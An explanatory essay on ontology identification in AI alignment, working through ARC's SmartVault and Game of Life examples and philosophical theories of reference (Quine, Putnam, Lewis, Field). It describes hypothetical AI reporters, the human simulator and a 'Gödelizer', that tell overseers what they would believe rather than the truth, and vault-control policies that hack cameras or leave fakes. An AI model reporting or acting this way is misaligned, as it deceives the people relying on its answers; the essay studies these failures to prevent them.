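# What fixes the referent of a human concept inside a richer world model

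## The diamond in the vault and what a correct translation would be

An AI system that predicts what will happen needs some internal representation of the world, which researchers call a world model. The model's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. A person's world model contains chairs, diamonds and other people, but a trained network's may contain none of these as separate items and still predict what a camera will show better than any person could. If people want to ask such a system about chairs and diamonds, something has to translate from its world model into theirs.

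Ontology identification is the problem of finding that translation. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, but a large part of it is an old question in the philosophy of language about what makes a word or concept stand for one thing in the world and not another. Philosophers call that thing the referent. The question matters in practice because two translations can agree on every case anyone has checked and disagree on the next one. Some fact has to make one of them right and the other wrong, and it is hard to say what that fact is.

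### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the problem with the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond. An AI operates the vault's sensors and actuators to stop thieves. The core of the AI is a predictor, a trained model that takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show if the vault carried out those actions. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and a search procedure picks actions accordingly. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for any person to follow. One that scores well might protect the diamond, but it might instead replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look the same.

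The report therefore adds a reporter, a second component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The idea is that the predictor must already have this information. If it correctly forecasts footage of a diamond because a thief will hack the camera, its computation must account for the hacking.

To make the problem concrete, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables, drawn as nodes, with arrows running from each variable to the ones that depend on it. Each node has probabilities for its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it, and together these determine the probability of every combination of values. Given the values of the observed nodes, the net yields probabilities for the rest, which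 are called latent variables. In the predictor's net, a latent variable might be the voltage on a wire, or something that no language has a word for. Nobody thinks that people or neural networks really are Bayes nets. Christiano and colleagues use them because a predictor could work this way at least some of the time, and a method for getting honest answers should still work when it does.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives a simple example of translation. The human net has a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net has a node for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever is there. The translation loops over the positions to find the diamond, checks which of the human options its coordinates fall under, and sets the human node to that option.

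This is hard to dispute, but the example assumes that the predictor already has the concept of a diamond. Its nodes take "diamond" as a value, so the function only has to convert one way of representing locations into another. If the nodes held the strengths of quantum fields, something would first have to determine which field configurations count as a diamond. Christiano and colleagues also allow for a harder case, in which the net that predicts best contains nothing like the familiar nodes.

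### Two reporters with the same score

A reporter that applies such functions is a direct translator. It answers questions by mapping the predictor's own beliefs onto human concepts. The report contrasts it with a human simulator, which takes only the footage from the predictor and works out what a person who saw it would conclude.

The difference is easy to write down. Let s be a history of events as the human's world model describes it, P the probabilities that the human gives to such histories, and O(s) the observation that a history would produce. A person who sees the observation ω keeps the histories that would have produced ω and reads the answer to a question q off what is left:

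HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The human simulator computes this. The direct translator does its inference in the machine's model, which has its own histories s′, probabilities P′ and observation function O′, and then applies a map c from machine histories to human ones:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The problem is not trivial because the human simulator is also a map between the two world models. Given a machine history s′, it works out what the camera would show and returns the distribution over human histories that would produce the same footage: c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)). For example, one machine history may have a diamond in the vault, while in another a hacked camera shows a diamond that is not there. The map c sends the first to "diamond present" and the second to "camera hacked", but c* sends both to "diamond present".

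Suppose that people train the reporter only on cases they can check. In each of those cases, the human histories that fit the footage all give the same true answer, so the two formulas return the same thing and both reporters get a perfect score. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator reproduces their mistakes and scores higher than the other reporter. The reporters give different answers only where the footage misleads people, and nobody has reliable labels for those cases.

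### The same problem in the Game of Life

The example of the diamond in the vault leaves a lot vague, so the 2021 report repeats the argument in the Game of Life, a toy universe devised by the mathematician John Conway. It is a flat grid of cells, each with eight neighbours and either alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and all other cells die or stay dead. The predictor has learned these rules, which are the only physics in this universe, and its beliefs are a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid.

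The people in this world see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, never an individual cell. They have built up a short list of objects from the way these totals change. An A has size 4 and stays still. A B has size 3 and moves back and forth. A D has size 5 and moves diagonally, so a D at location (4, 10) at time 30 will be at (5, 11) at time 34. They call anything they cannot classify Active or Stable, and they know that Active things emit a D on about 2% of steps. They can predict a good deal about Ds without knowing that a D is five live cells in a particular arrangement, which players of the game call a glider.

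When we ask both reporters for the probability that location (5, 11) contains a D at time 34, the direct translator looks up the cell pattern for "D", goes through the machine's histories, and adds up the probability of those in which that pattern is at (5, 11) at time 34. The human simulator goes through the same histories, but for each one it computes the block totals, runs human inference on them, and counts the probability that people would then give to a D at that location.

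When an ordinary glider is on its way, both answers are near 1. Suppose instead that the grid contains a large contraption that makes the totals rise and fall as a passing D would, but the five-cell pattern never appears at (5, 11). The direct translator's answer is then 0, while the human simulator's is still near 1. The game's rules allow such a contraption. A follow-up, the Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, accepts that a machine inside the game could convince observers that a glider is present, at least if their sensors are part of the grid.

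The example is exact about what each reporter computes but much less exact about why the direct translator is right. In the report's pseudocode, a function called convert_pattern maps "D" to the five cells, but it has no body, only a comment saying that it returns the pattern corresponding to the object. Christiano and colleagues can fill it in because they invented the world and drew up the people's list of objects with gliders in mind. Someone who had only the cell rules and the people's beliefs about Ds would have to find the pattern, and would need a criterion for deciding whether it was the right one.

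### Three questions that are easy to run together

A node in the machine's model that is active whenever the footage shows a diamond might represent diamonds, diamond-like footage, or people's belief that a diamond is there.

When the people of the grid talk about a D, they might mean the five-cell pattern or anything that shifts the totals that way.

In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues sketch how the correct map between the two models depends on how each model maps to the world. Both nets predict well because of some real correspondence between their nodes and the world. Direct translation would combine these correspondences, going from the predictor's nodes to reality and then from reality to the human's nodes. They add that they have no precise way to specify what these mapping functions should do, or even why to expect that they exist.

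The sketch is useful mainly because it shows where an account can fall short. A complete theory of what every part of a network represents would not settle whether "D" means the pattern or the shift in totals. That takes a theory of what people mean by "D", and even a complete one would not locate it in a network. If a human concept picks out nothing real, the route through reality is missing its middle step, and someone still has to decide what the reporter should answer.

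Most of the 2021 report is about how to train a reporter, which is a separate question. Its proposals penalise reporters for being complex, for being slow, or for relying on variables that the predictor computes late, in the hope of selecting the direct translator. They all assume that a correct map exists, but none of the penalties defines it. In the Game of Life, the lookup from names to patterns grows in proportion to the number of cells in the patterns, while the people's rules about how objects behave grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simplest reporter may well be the human simulator.

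### Five things that could have happened to the diamond

"The diamond is still there" combines several claims. The object has to be the right kind of thing, a diamond and not a piece of glass, and the right individual, the owner's diamond and not someone else's. "There" specifies where it has to be. "Still" means that the same diamond has to have lasted from the earlier time to now, so a theory must include some account of which changes a diamond can survive.

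A theory may settle one of these and leave the rest open. The (x, y, z) example deals with place. The Game of Life example stipulates kind and place but leaves individuals open, because its questions are all about whether a location contains a type of object at a given time. The answers would not change if a D broke up and a new D took over its path. ARC's follow-up does consider this kind of replacement. If a glider hits debris and a new glider immediately forms nearby, heading for the same sensor, ARC would not want to attribute the resulting readings to a glider that made the whole trip.

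Theories of concepts are easier to state loosely than precisely, so it helps to fix the examples before looking at any theory. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes recent mathematical work in this area for its unsatisfactory stock of examples and for using too much hand-waving to connect them to the mathematics. In all five cases below, the owner's diamond starts on the pedestal and the camera keeps showing a diamond.

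| Case | What happened | What is on the pedestal now |
|---|---|---|
| The screen | A thief took the diamond and made the camera show a recording | Nothing |
| The glass copy | A thief took the diamond and left a fake | Cut glass |
| The swap | Someone exchanged the diamond for another of identical structure | A different diamond |
| The rebuild | Someone replaced the diamond's atoms, one by one, with other carbon atoms | A diamond with none of its original atoms |
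| The mimic | Tiny machines took the diamond's place and reproduce every measurement | No carbon lattice at all |

The diamond has clearly been stolen in both the screen and glass copy cases, so a standard that gives the answer "yes" in either has failed. The screen stops the camera from showing the room, but with the glass copy the camera works perfectly and records what is in front of it, so a standard that only checks whether the sensors are working will accept the fake.

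The swap preserves kind and place but changes which individual diamond is in the vault. Whether that matters depends on why the owner wanted the diamond. It makes no difference to a workshop that needs a cutting edge, but someone who inherited the stone has lost an heirloom. The rebuild also preserves kind and place, so the only question is whether the rebuilt diamond is still the original one.

In the mimic case, it is unclear whether the object is a diamond at all. Weighing it or scratching something with it would reveal a glass fake, but not the machines. A chemist who learned about the machines would presumably deny that the object is a diamond. But a jeweller from before atomic chemistry, who knew diamonds by their hardness and sparkle, believed nothing about them that the mimic contradicts.

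### Earlier versions of the problem

The first write-up of ontology identification that Christiano and colleagues know of is de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which considers a single agent that replaces its own ontology. Suppose the agent's goal is to keep a region of space at some temperature, which its programmers specified in terms of the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all. Let U be the goal, defined on the states of the old ontology O₀, and let O₁ be the new ontology. De Blanc proposes finding a map φ from O₁ to O₀ and using U∘φ, which translates each new state into old terms and then scores it as before. The map may be probabilistic. De Blanc chooses φ, together with a rough inverse, so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible and both make similar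 predictions about the agent's sensory input.

In the worked example, an agent believes that a corridor has four positions, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and discovers that there are five. In the best of ten runs of a simple search, the ends mapped to the ends and the new middle position split about evenly between the two old inner ones, so the goal still picked out the right-hand end, which is the sensible result. But Christiano and colleagues point out that the criterion would favor the wrong translation if a sensor were tampered with. If the world is in state X but the sensors make it look to a person like state Y, mapping X to Y reproduces the person's model best.

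Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early alignment researcher, changed the example to diamonds. The task is to describe a program that, with unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems easy to define, as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. But suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and restrict the agent to hypotheses built from indivisible atoms. When experiments turn up evidence of quantum physics, the agent's best remaining hypothesis is that a gigantic computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding it the results. The agent therefore tries to make diamond in the universe outside that computer. Even an agent with a better range of hypotheses would face cases that its definition doesn't settle, such as whether carbon-14 counts. Yudkowsky's agent only has to identify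 diamond as a kind of material, though, while the owner of a vault usually wants a particular diamond.

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) moved the question from one changing agent to a person and a machine. Wentworth argues that what people care about is mostly a function of latent variables in their own world models, such as trees, cars, and the happiness of strangers they will never meet. They care about the actual values of those variables, not their own estimates, so fooling them does not give them what they want. But the variables belong to a model that may be wrong. For example, a person can sincerely want ghosts to be happy. Wentworth therefore asks which variables, "if any", in the world or in another model correspond to a person's latent variables, and what "correspondence" would even mean. Christiano and colleagues consider this essentially the same problem as theirs.

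### Why ARC left the definition for later

ARC's own version is deliberately narrow. Christiano and colleagues want correct answers only to questions that already make sense to people, and only where anyone who understood the situation would see that one answer is right. For example, if people blamed influenza on miasma and an AI's model contained viruses, ARC would not count a strange answer about miasma as a compelling failure of a training method, because the human notion of miasma is too poorly defined to support unambiguous statements.

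They postponed a definition partly because of how they work. One side proposes a training method, and the other looks for a case in which it produces a reporter that is definitely wrong. This process needs only cases where the right answer is undisputed, and the Game of Life provides them. Similarly, they listed signs that a model "knows" something instead of defining the term. They also hoped that narrow answers would be enough for safety, since something has already gone wrong once it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can take up the hard questions later.

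This is a sound way to refute training methods. It is less help in approving one, because a reporter that passes every undisputed case will also answer the disputed ones. The screen and the glass copy clearly fall inside ARC's restriction. The rebuild falls outside it, or at its edge, because ARC uses the replacement of a diamond's atoms over many years as an example of a robbery that is not a central case. ARC comes close to settling the swap when it says that if someone secretly exchanges a chair for an identical one, it is unambiguously wrong to answer that this is the same chair and that nothing has happened to it. That verdict depends on the causal history of the chair's appearance.

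The mimic, a swarm of machines in the shape of a diamond, is harder to classify because it resembles two cases that Christiano and colleagues treat differently. They want a reporter to expose automata that pass for humans on camera, but they do not require it to decide whether a strawberry assembled from scratch is really a strawberry. The restriction also depends on which questions a person who understood the situation would find unambiguous, and someone who came to understand the mimic in the AI's terms might no longer mean quite the same thing by "diamond".

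## Why agreement on answers does not settle what words refer to

The direct translator and the human simulator agree in every case that people can check, so training on those cases cannot distinguish them. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine described a similar problem in translation between human languages. He argued that two translators could both match everything a speaker would ever say and still disagree about what the speaker's words refer to, and that neither would be wrong.

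### Rabbits and rabbit parts

A linguist meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a first guess. The linguist has already worked out the words for yes and no, so the next step is to point at other things and ask "Gavagai?" The speaker says yes to more rabbits and no to an owl. From here the argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* presents it, goes roughly like this:

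1. The only facts that bear on a translation are the speaker's dispositions to accept or reject sentences in observable circumstances.
2. These dispositions give each sentence a stimulus meaning, which is the set of sensory stimulations that would lead the speaker to accept or reject it.
3. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so is an undetached part of a rabbit, such as an ear, and so is a rabbit stage, a brief slice of a rabbit's life. "Lo, a rabbit", "Lo, an undetached rabbit part" and "Lo, a rabbit stage" therefore all have the same stimulus meaning as "Gavagai".
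4. Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages are different things.
5. So the facts that bear on translation do not determine which of them "gavagai" refers to, and there are no other facts that could.

Quine argued that a linguist cannot find out whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to rabbit parts just by asking whether one gavagai is the same as another. The linguist must first have translated "is the same as". If the linguist points to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and the speaker says that this gavagai is the same as that one, the answer seems to rule out rabbit parts, since the ear and the foot are different parts. But if the speaker's phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", the answer fits rabbit parts too. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor developed stronger versions of the objection that a speaker's answers can rule out rabbit parts, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard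 defended Quine, arguing that a translator can always make another adjustment elsewhere.

Reinterpreting one word can require reinterpreting others to keep the answers right. Suppose a reporter took "diamond" to refer to diamond stages but left the word "same" alone. If the owner asked whether the vault held the same diamond as the day before, the reporter would say no, because yesterday's stage is over. To answer correctly, it would also have to read "the same diamond" as "a stage of the same diamond".

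The easiest premise to reject is that only facts about behaviour are relevant. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence always leaves room for more than one theory, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that translation has an extra problem, because rival translations remain even after someone has settled on a theory of nature and, with it, every physical fact. But this follows only if the physical facts that matter for meaning are facts about speech. Quine thought they were, and *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes a passage in which he held that only "people's speech dispositions" could settle whether two expressions mean the same. Researchers can read every weight and activation in a trained network as well as its answers, so the rabbit case may not carry over to machines. However, a related argument does not depend on Quine's view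 of the evidence.

### A scrambled dictionary

A small world contains three objects: a diamond and a camera, which are in the vault, and a glass copy, which is outside. The language has a name for each object and two predicates, "is pure carbon" and "is in the vault". A dictionary lists what each name refers to and which objects each predicate applies to. We can scramble it by replacing the diamond with the copy, the copy with the camera, and the camera with the diamond in every entry.

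| Expression | Normal dictionary | Scrambled dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| "the diamond" | the diamond | the glass copy |
| "the copy" | the glass copy | the camera |
| "the camera" | the camera | the diamond |
| "is pure carbon" | the diamond | the glass copy |
| "is in the vault" | the diamond, the camera | the glass copy, the diamond |

"The diamond is in the vault" is true under both the normal dictionary and the scrambled one, where "the diamond" refers to the glass copy and "is in the vault" applies to it. Under both dictionaries, "The copy is in the vault" is false and "everything that is pure carbon is in the vault" is true.

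The two dictionaries still agree after a thief takes the diamond. The normal "is in the vault" now applies only to the camera. The scrambled version substitutes the diamond for the camera, so it applies only to the diamond in the thief's pocket. "The diamond is in the vault" is now false under both dictionaries.

This works for any number of objects. Let I be the normal dictionary and let π be a permutation, a rule that sends each object to exactly one object and leaves none out. The scrambled dictionary I* is then:

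I*(a) = π(I(a)) for each name a

I*(F) = {π(x) : x is in I(F)} for each predicate F

Because π never sends two objects to the same place, I*(a) is in I*(F) exactly when I(a) is in I(F). For a relation such as "films", π acts on both members of each pair. Every simple sentence therefore keeps its truth value, and so does every sentence built from simple ones with "not" and "and". Sentences with "every" and "some" also keep their truth values, because π only reorders the objects they range over. Three objects give six dictionaries, including the normal one, and n objects give n!.

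Hilary Putnam's *Models and Reality* (1980) describes an interpretation in which "cat" refers to dogs, "dog" refers to cats, and all the other predicates are adjusted to preserve everything that people believe. The mathematics is unlikely to contain a mistake. Button's *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments* distinguishes this permutation argument from two others that Putnam built on mathematical logic, and defends all three against most technical objections.

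### Putnam's argument and Lewis's reply

Putnam went further and argued that if only people's observations and the theory they accept fix what their words refer to, an ideal theory cannot be false. An ideal theory is consistent, agrees with every observation and has every other virtue that scientists look for. By a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, any consistent theory of the standard logical form has a model, meaning a collection of objects and an assignment of words to them under which all its sentences are true. Putnam takes such a model and replaces the objects that stand in for observable things with the real observable things. The resulting interpretation fits every observation and makes the whole theory true. If nothing else fixes reference, nothing counts against this interpretation, so the theory cannot be false.

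David Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, calls this conclusion incredible. He adds that Putnam needed neither Gödel's theorem nor an ideal theory to reach it, because almost any world can satisfy almost any theory, as long as the theory is consistent and the world contains enough things.

The screen case shows what is wrong with the conclusion. The owner believes the diamond is on the pedestal, and the owner's beliefs are consistent and fit all the footage. If only the footage counts as observation, some interpretation makes this belief true even though the pedestal is empty. A translator whose only rule was to make people's beliefs true could therefore answer "yes" when asked after the theft whether the diamond is there.

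Putnam argues that we cannot settle what words refer to just by adding a causal requirement, such as that "diamond" must refer to whatever has the right causal connection to people's use of the word. He calls this "just adding more theory", because the requirement is one more set of sentences, and an interpretation can scramble its words "refers" and "causes" along with the rest. The causal theory of reference is then true under every scrambled interpretation. According to Putnam, the new sentences would help only if something had already attached "causes" to one particular relation.

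Lewis replies that Putnam has mistaken what the constraint is. It requires an interpretation to assign referents that really do stand in the causal relation, rather than to make a certain theory about causation true. The constraint can therefore rule out the scrambled dictionaries even if people don't know about it and never chose it.

When a defender of determinate reference proposes a constraint that fixes what words refer to, Putnam can ask what makes the words describing that constraint refer to anything, and he can ask the same about the words in every further answer. Lewis grants that the defender cannot win an argument under those rules, but "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another." The defender may still have described the right constraint, and if so, that constraint gives the words in the description definite referents.

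This reply removes Putnam's reason for thinking that no constraint could work, but it leaves open which constraint fixes reference. Lewis is confident that there is one mainly because Putnam's conclusion is so hard to believe. He proposes that some things are by nature better suited to be referents than others, but this is only one of several candidates. A constraint can also make one translation correct without influencing the process that trains a reporter.

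### A reporter that builds its own dictionary

One argument in the alignment literature applies Putnam's point to training. Suppose training could guarantee a translator that is honest in a limited sense: it has a dictionary from English words to parts of the predictor's network, and it always reports what the dictionary implies. The dictionary itself must still be learned, and training rewards only agreement with a human teacher's answers. The predictor can't correct a bad dictionary the way a misunderstood person can correct an interpreter. So training will favour any dictionary that makes the teacher's answers true, even if it pairs "diamond" with the predictor's representation of eggs.

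More data would eliminate many of these dictionaries, because they rely on accidental correlations and few such correlations hold for every possible question. But it would not eliminate a "Gödelizer", a reporter that builds a new dictionary whenever it needs one. It works out how the teacher would answer a question, then constructs an interpretation of the predictor's network under which that answer is true, much as logicians construct a model for a set of sentences. In the screen case, the teacher would say that the diamond is on the pedestal, so the Gödelizer finds a dictionary that makes this true and answers "yes". It meets the definition of an honest translator, yet it gives exactly the same answers as a human simulator.

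Requiring true answers does not rule out the Gödelizer, because its answers are true under some interpretation. The owner wants answers that are true under the intended interpretation, but the training signal does not specify which one that is. Adding sentences about reference to the training data would not help, since a Gödelizer can make those true as well. In training, any constraint that consists of more labelled answers can fairly be called "just more theory". A constraint of the sort Lewis had in mind would have to act on how the reporter connects words to the network.

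Experiments show that maps onto a network can be just as easy to construct, although nobody appears to have found a Gödelizer in a trained system. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) examines a common test of whether a network implements a given algorithm. One task is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Researchers learn a map that assigns part of the network's internal state to this variable, replace that part with the corresponding part of the network's state for a different sentence, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

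The test is more demanding than checking for agreement on answers, because it intervenes on the network's internal state, but a bad map can still pass it. With a sufficiently flexible map, randomly initialised language models got perfect scores even though they could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues also proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any algorithm can be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves the task.

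The maps scored low when the researchers used one set of names for training and a different set for testing. New cases can therefore expose a map that has merely fitted its training data. They would not expose a Gödelizer, which constructs a new interpretation for each case, unless people knew the right answer in cases the teacher would get wrong.

### Which disagreements matter to the owner

The scrambled dictionary and the Gödelizer both get the referent of "diamond" wrong, but only the Gödelizer misinforms anybody. The scrambled dictionary illustrates word-level indeterminacy, in which rival interpretations assign different referents to words but the same truth value to every sentence in every situation. The Gödelizer illustrates sentence-level indeterminacy, in which rival interpretations assign the same truth values to the sentences people have checked but different ones to some of the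 others.

Quine made a similar distinction. The gavagai argument doesn't affect whether whole sentences are true, because "Lo, a rabbit" and "Lo, an undetached rabbit part" are true on the same occasions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Quine considered a separate argument deeper. According to that argument, two theories can fit all possible observations and still differ in their claims about what nobody can observe. A translator could attribute either theory to a foreign speaker, so the same sentence might be true under one translation and false under another.

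Indeterminacy in what individual words refer to does not threaten honest reporting. A reporter with a fully scrambled dictionary still says "yes" when the diamond is in the vault and "no" when it is not, and it answers every follow-up question about carbon, cameras or thieves just as well. The owner has no reason to care that "the diamond" refers to a piece of glass in that dictionary. The scrambling would matter if someone used a single entry on its own for another purpose. For example, a robot told to guard whatever object the dictionary lists under "the diamond" would guard the glass.

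Sentence-level indeterminacy is the real threat, because the direct translator and the human simulator disagree about whether the diamond is there. But their disagreement is less deep than the one that worried Quine, whose rival theories fit every possible observation. In the screen case, anyone who walks into the vault can see that the pedestal is empty. So there is a fact about the diamond, but the training data leaves it out. This is the ordinary shortage of evidence that Chomsky described, and it gives no reason to doubt that one of the two reporters is right. The mimic is closer to Quine's problem, since it reproduces every measurement that people could use to tell it from a diamond.

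### When a word has more than one referent

Scrambled dictionaries make it look as if a word must have exactly one referent or else could refer to anything. The philosopher Hartry Field proposed something in between in 1973. Field's example was the word "mass" in Newton's physics. Relativity theory has two quantities that could be its referent. Rest mass, m₀, is the same at every speed, while relativistic mass grows with speed v:

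m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. At 30 metres per second, the two differ by about five parts in a thousand trillion, so nothing in Newton's use of the word favoured either. At 80% of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is two thirds larger.

Newton believed that mass does not depend on speed and that momentum is mass times velocity. The first belief is true of rest mass, but at high speeds the second is true only of relativistic mass. Field argues that Newton's word "mass" partially denoted each of these quantities. On his account, a sentence is true if it is true for both quantities, false if it is false for both, and otherwise neither. "A moving planet has mass" is therefore true, while "mass does not depend on speed" has no definite truth value. Lewis accepts this kind of moderate indeterminacy, in which the rival interpretations have a lot in common, and considers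 it quite different from the radical kind in Putnam's argument.

Partial denotation suits the rebuild case. Suppose the owner's word "diamond" partially denotes both a carbon structure that can survive having its atoms replaced and the original collection of atoms. "The diamond is on the pedestal" is then true if the word refers to the structure and false if it refers to the original atoms, so an honest reporter should say that the question is unsettled and explain why. In the screen case, both the structure and the atoms are gone, so the answer is "no".

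Partial denotation only works with a short list of candidates. If every interpretation that fits the checked answers counted, the list would include the human simulator's, under which the diamond is still on the pedestal after the theft. "The diamond is on the pedestal" would then be neither true nor false in the screen case, even though the diamond is gone. Partial denotation gives a reporter a way to handle several good candidates, but something else has to exclude the bad ones.

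### Whether an AI system has one set of beliefs

The same dispute has begun over the beliefs of AI systems. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes to work out a system's beliefs and goals from its computations and environment and to log them over time. He concedes that theories based on how a system uses its internal states often leave indeterminacies. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, argues that if a system's beliefs and desires are whatever best makes sense of its behaviour and internal organisation, incompatible sets of them may do so equally well. There would then be no unique log to recover, and the contents of any log would depend partly on the interpreter's prior choices. The abstract concludes that researchers must either give up this view of belief or find stricter constraints.

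The abstract gives no example of two such interpretations of a real system, so the worry is still general. It has some technical support, because Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that several different algorithms can fit the same network. So access to the network's internals, which Quine's linguist never had, does not guarantee a single interpretation.

But the owner of the vault does not need a unique interpretation. Two logs written in different terms would be equally useful if they always matched on whether the diamond was there, and a log could include a flag for cases where reasonable interpretations give different answers. The hard part is deciding which interpretations are reasonable. Sutter and colleagues can rule out most of the bad maps by allowing only simple, linear ones, but some networks appear to store information in non-linear ways, and they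 know of no principled rule for how complicated a map may be.

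## Reference fixed by what people believe about a thing

An obvious way to rule out bad interpretations of "diamond" is to check them against what people believe about diamonds, such as that they are hard, clear and made of carbon. If "hard", "clear" and "carbon" keep their ordinary referents, a dictionary that pairs "diamond" with eggs makes these beliefs false. On the descriptive standard, a word refers to whatever best fits the beliefs people associate with it.

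### From one description to many

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell held an early version of this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003), they thought that a speaker refers to something by thinking of it as the only thing with a certain feature, provided that it really is the only one. Different speakers may rely on different features. For example, one person thinks of George W. Bush as a former president, while Laura Bush thinks of him as her husband.

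If a single description fixes what each person means by a word, two people can use the same word for different things without noticing. Suppose a guard thinks of the diamond as "the stone on the pedestal", while the owner thinks of it as "the stone my grandmother left me". After a thief replaces the diamond with a glass copy, the guard's description fits the copy and the owner's still fits the diamond.

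Later philosophers, including John Searle and P. F. Strawson, replaced the single description with a cluster of descriptions. Saul Kripke sets out this cluster theory in *Naming and Necessity* before rejecting it. On this theory, a name refers to the one object that has most of the properties the speaker believes it to have, counted equally or by weight. If the properties are weighted, some count more than others and some may not count at all. If no single object fits best, the name refers to nothing. Strawson counted every property equally. Kripke finds unequal weights more plausible, but adds that a theory has to specify what they are.

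Kripke also points out that a description can pick out a word's referent without giving the word's meaning. If "the diamond" meant "the stone the owner put on the pedestal on Monday", it would be a contradiction to say that the owner might have waited until Tuesday. There is no contradiction if the description only picks out the stone, which is all a translator needs it to do.

### The Ramsey–Lewis method

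David Lewis turned this idea into a procedure, building on work by Frank Ramsey. *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) introduces it with an example. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, and tells a long story about what each of them did. The listeners have never heard these names before, so only the story gives them meaning. If the listeners then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum.

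For the diamond, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Collect people's beliefs about the diamond and join them into one long sentence, T(diamond). Lewis includes only platitudes, which everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows.
2. Replace the word with a variable to get T(x): "x is hard, x is made of carbon, the owner put x on the pedestal on Monday", and so on. All the other words keep the meanings they already had.
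3. Look for things that make T(x) true. If there is exactly one, the word refers to it.
4. If nothing makes T(x) true, look for the thing that comes closest. The word refers to that thing if it comes close enough and nothing else comes equally close.

The last step allows for mistakes. If the detective said that Y went to the attic at 11:17, when it was really 11:37, the story is true of nobody, but the listeners still know who Y is. But a theory can be so far from the truth that its terms refer to nothing. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, gives the example of phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things released. Nothing comes close to fitting that theory. Lewis says a term also refers to nothing if two things fit its theory equally well, because any choice between them would be arbitrary.

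Lewis admits that closeness is "hard to analyze, but easy to understand". One way to make it precise is to give each belief a weight. Let wᵢ be the weight of belief i, and let sᵢ(x) be 1 if the belief is true of x and 0 if it is not. The score of a candidate x is then:

S(x) = (w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + … + wₙsₙ(x)) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The word refers to the candidate with the highest score, as long as there is no tie and the score reaches some threshold θ.

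### Scoring the five cases

Suppose the owner has six beliefs about the diamond, with weights that add up to 10, and θ is 0.6. The table lists scores for the original diamond after someone has taken it away, and for everything that might replace it. In these scores, the recording, not the stone someone once filmed, counts as the source of today's picture.

| Belief | Weight | Original, taken away | Recording | Glass copy | Second diamond | Rebuilt stone | Mimic |
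|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a carbon crystal | 3 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| It can scratch sapphire | 2 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The owner put it on the pedestal on Monday | 2 | yes | no | no | no | unclear | no |
| It looks clear and sparkling | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| It produces today's picture on the monitor | 1 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
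| It is on the pedestal today | 1 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Score out of 10** | | 8 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 8 or 10 | 5 |

In the screen and glass copy cases, the original scores much higher than the recording and the glass, so "the diamond" refers to the stone in the thief's bag. That stone is not on the pedestal, so the reporter should answer "no". The mimic also scores lower than the original. If the thief destroyed the original, the mimic is the only candidate left, but its score of 0.5 is below the threshold, so the phrase refers to nothing.

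In the swap, the two diamonds tie, so by Lewis's rule the phrase again refers to nothing. Only a belief about the stone's history or location can break the tie, because the diamonds are otherwise identical. Gareth Evans made a similar point about love, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes: no description in your mind determines which of two identical twins you are in love with. An owner who inherited the stone would presumably give the belief about Monday more weight, so the phrase would refer to the original. A workshop would give that belief less weight, and the phrase would refer to the replacement.

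In the rebuild case, the rebuilt stone's only rival is the heap of old atoms, which is no longer a crystal and can score at most 2. The rebuilt stone therefore wins, and the answer is "yes". But the method does not establish whether the rebuilt stone is the same diamond. The owner put it on the pedestal on Monday only if a diamond can survive the loss of all its atoms, and the beliefs in the table do not settle whether it can.

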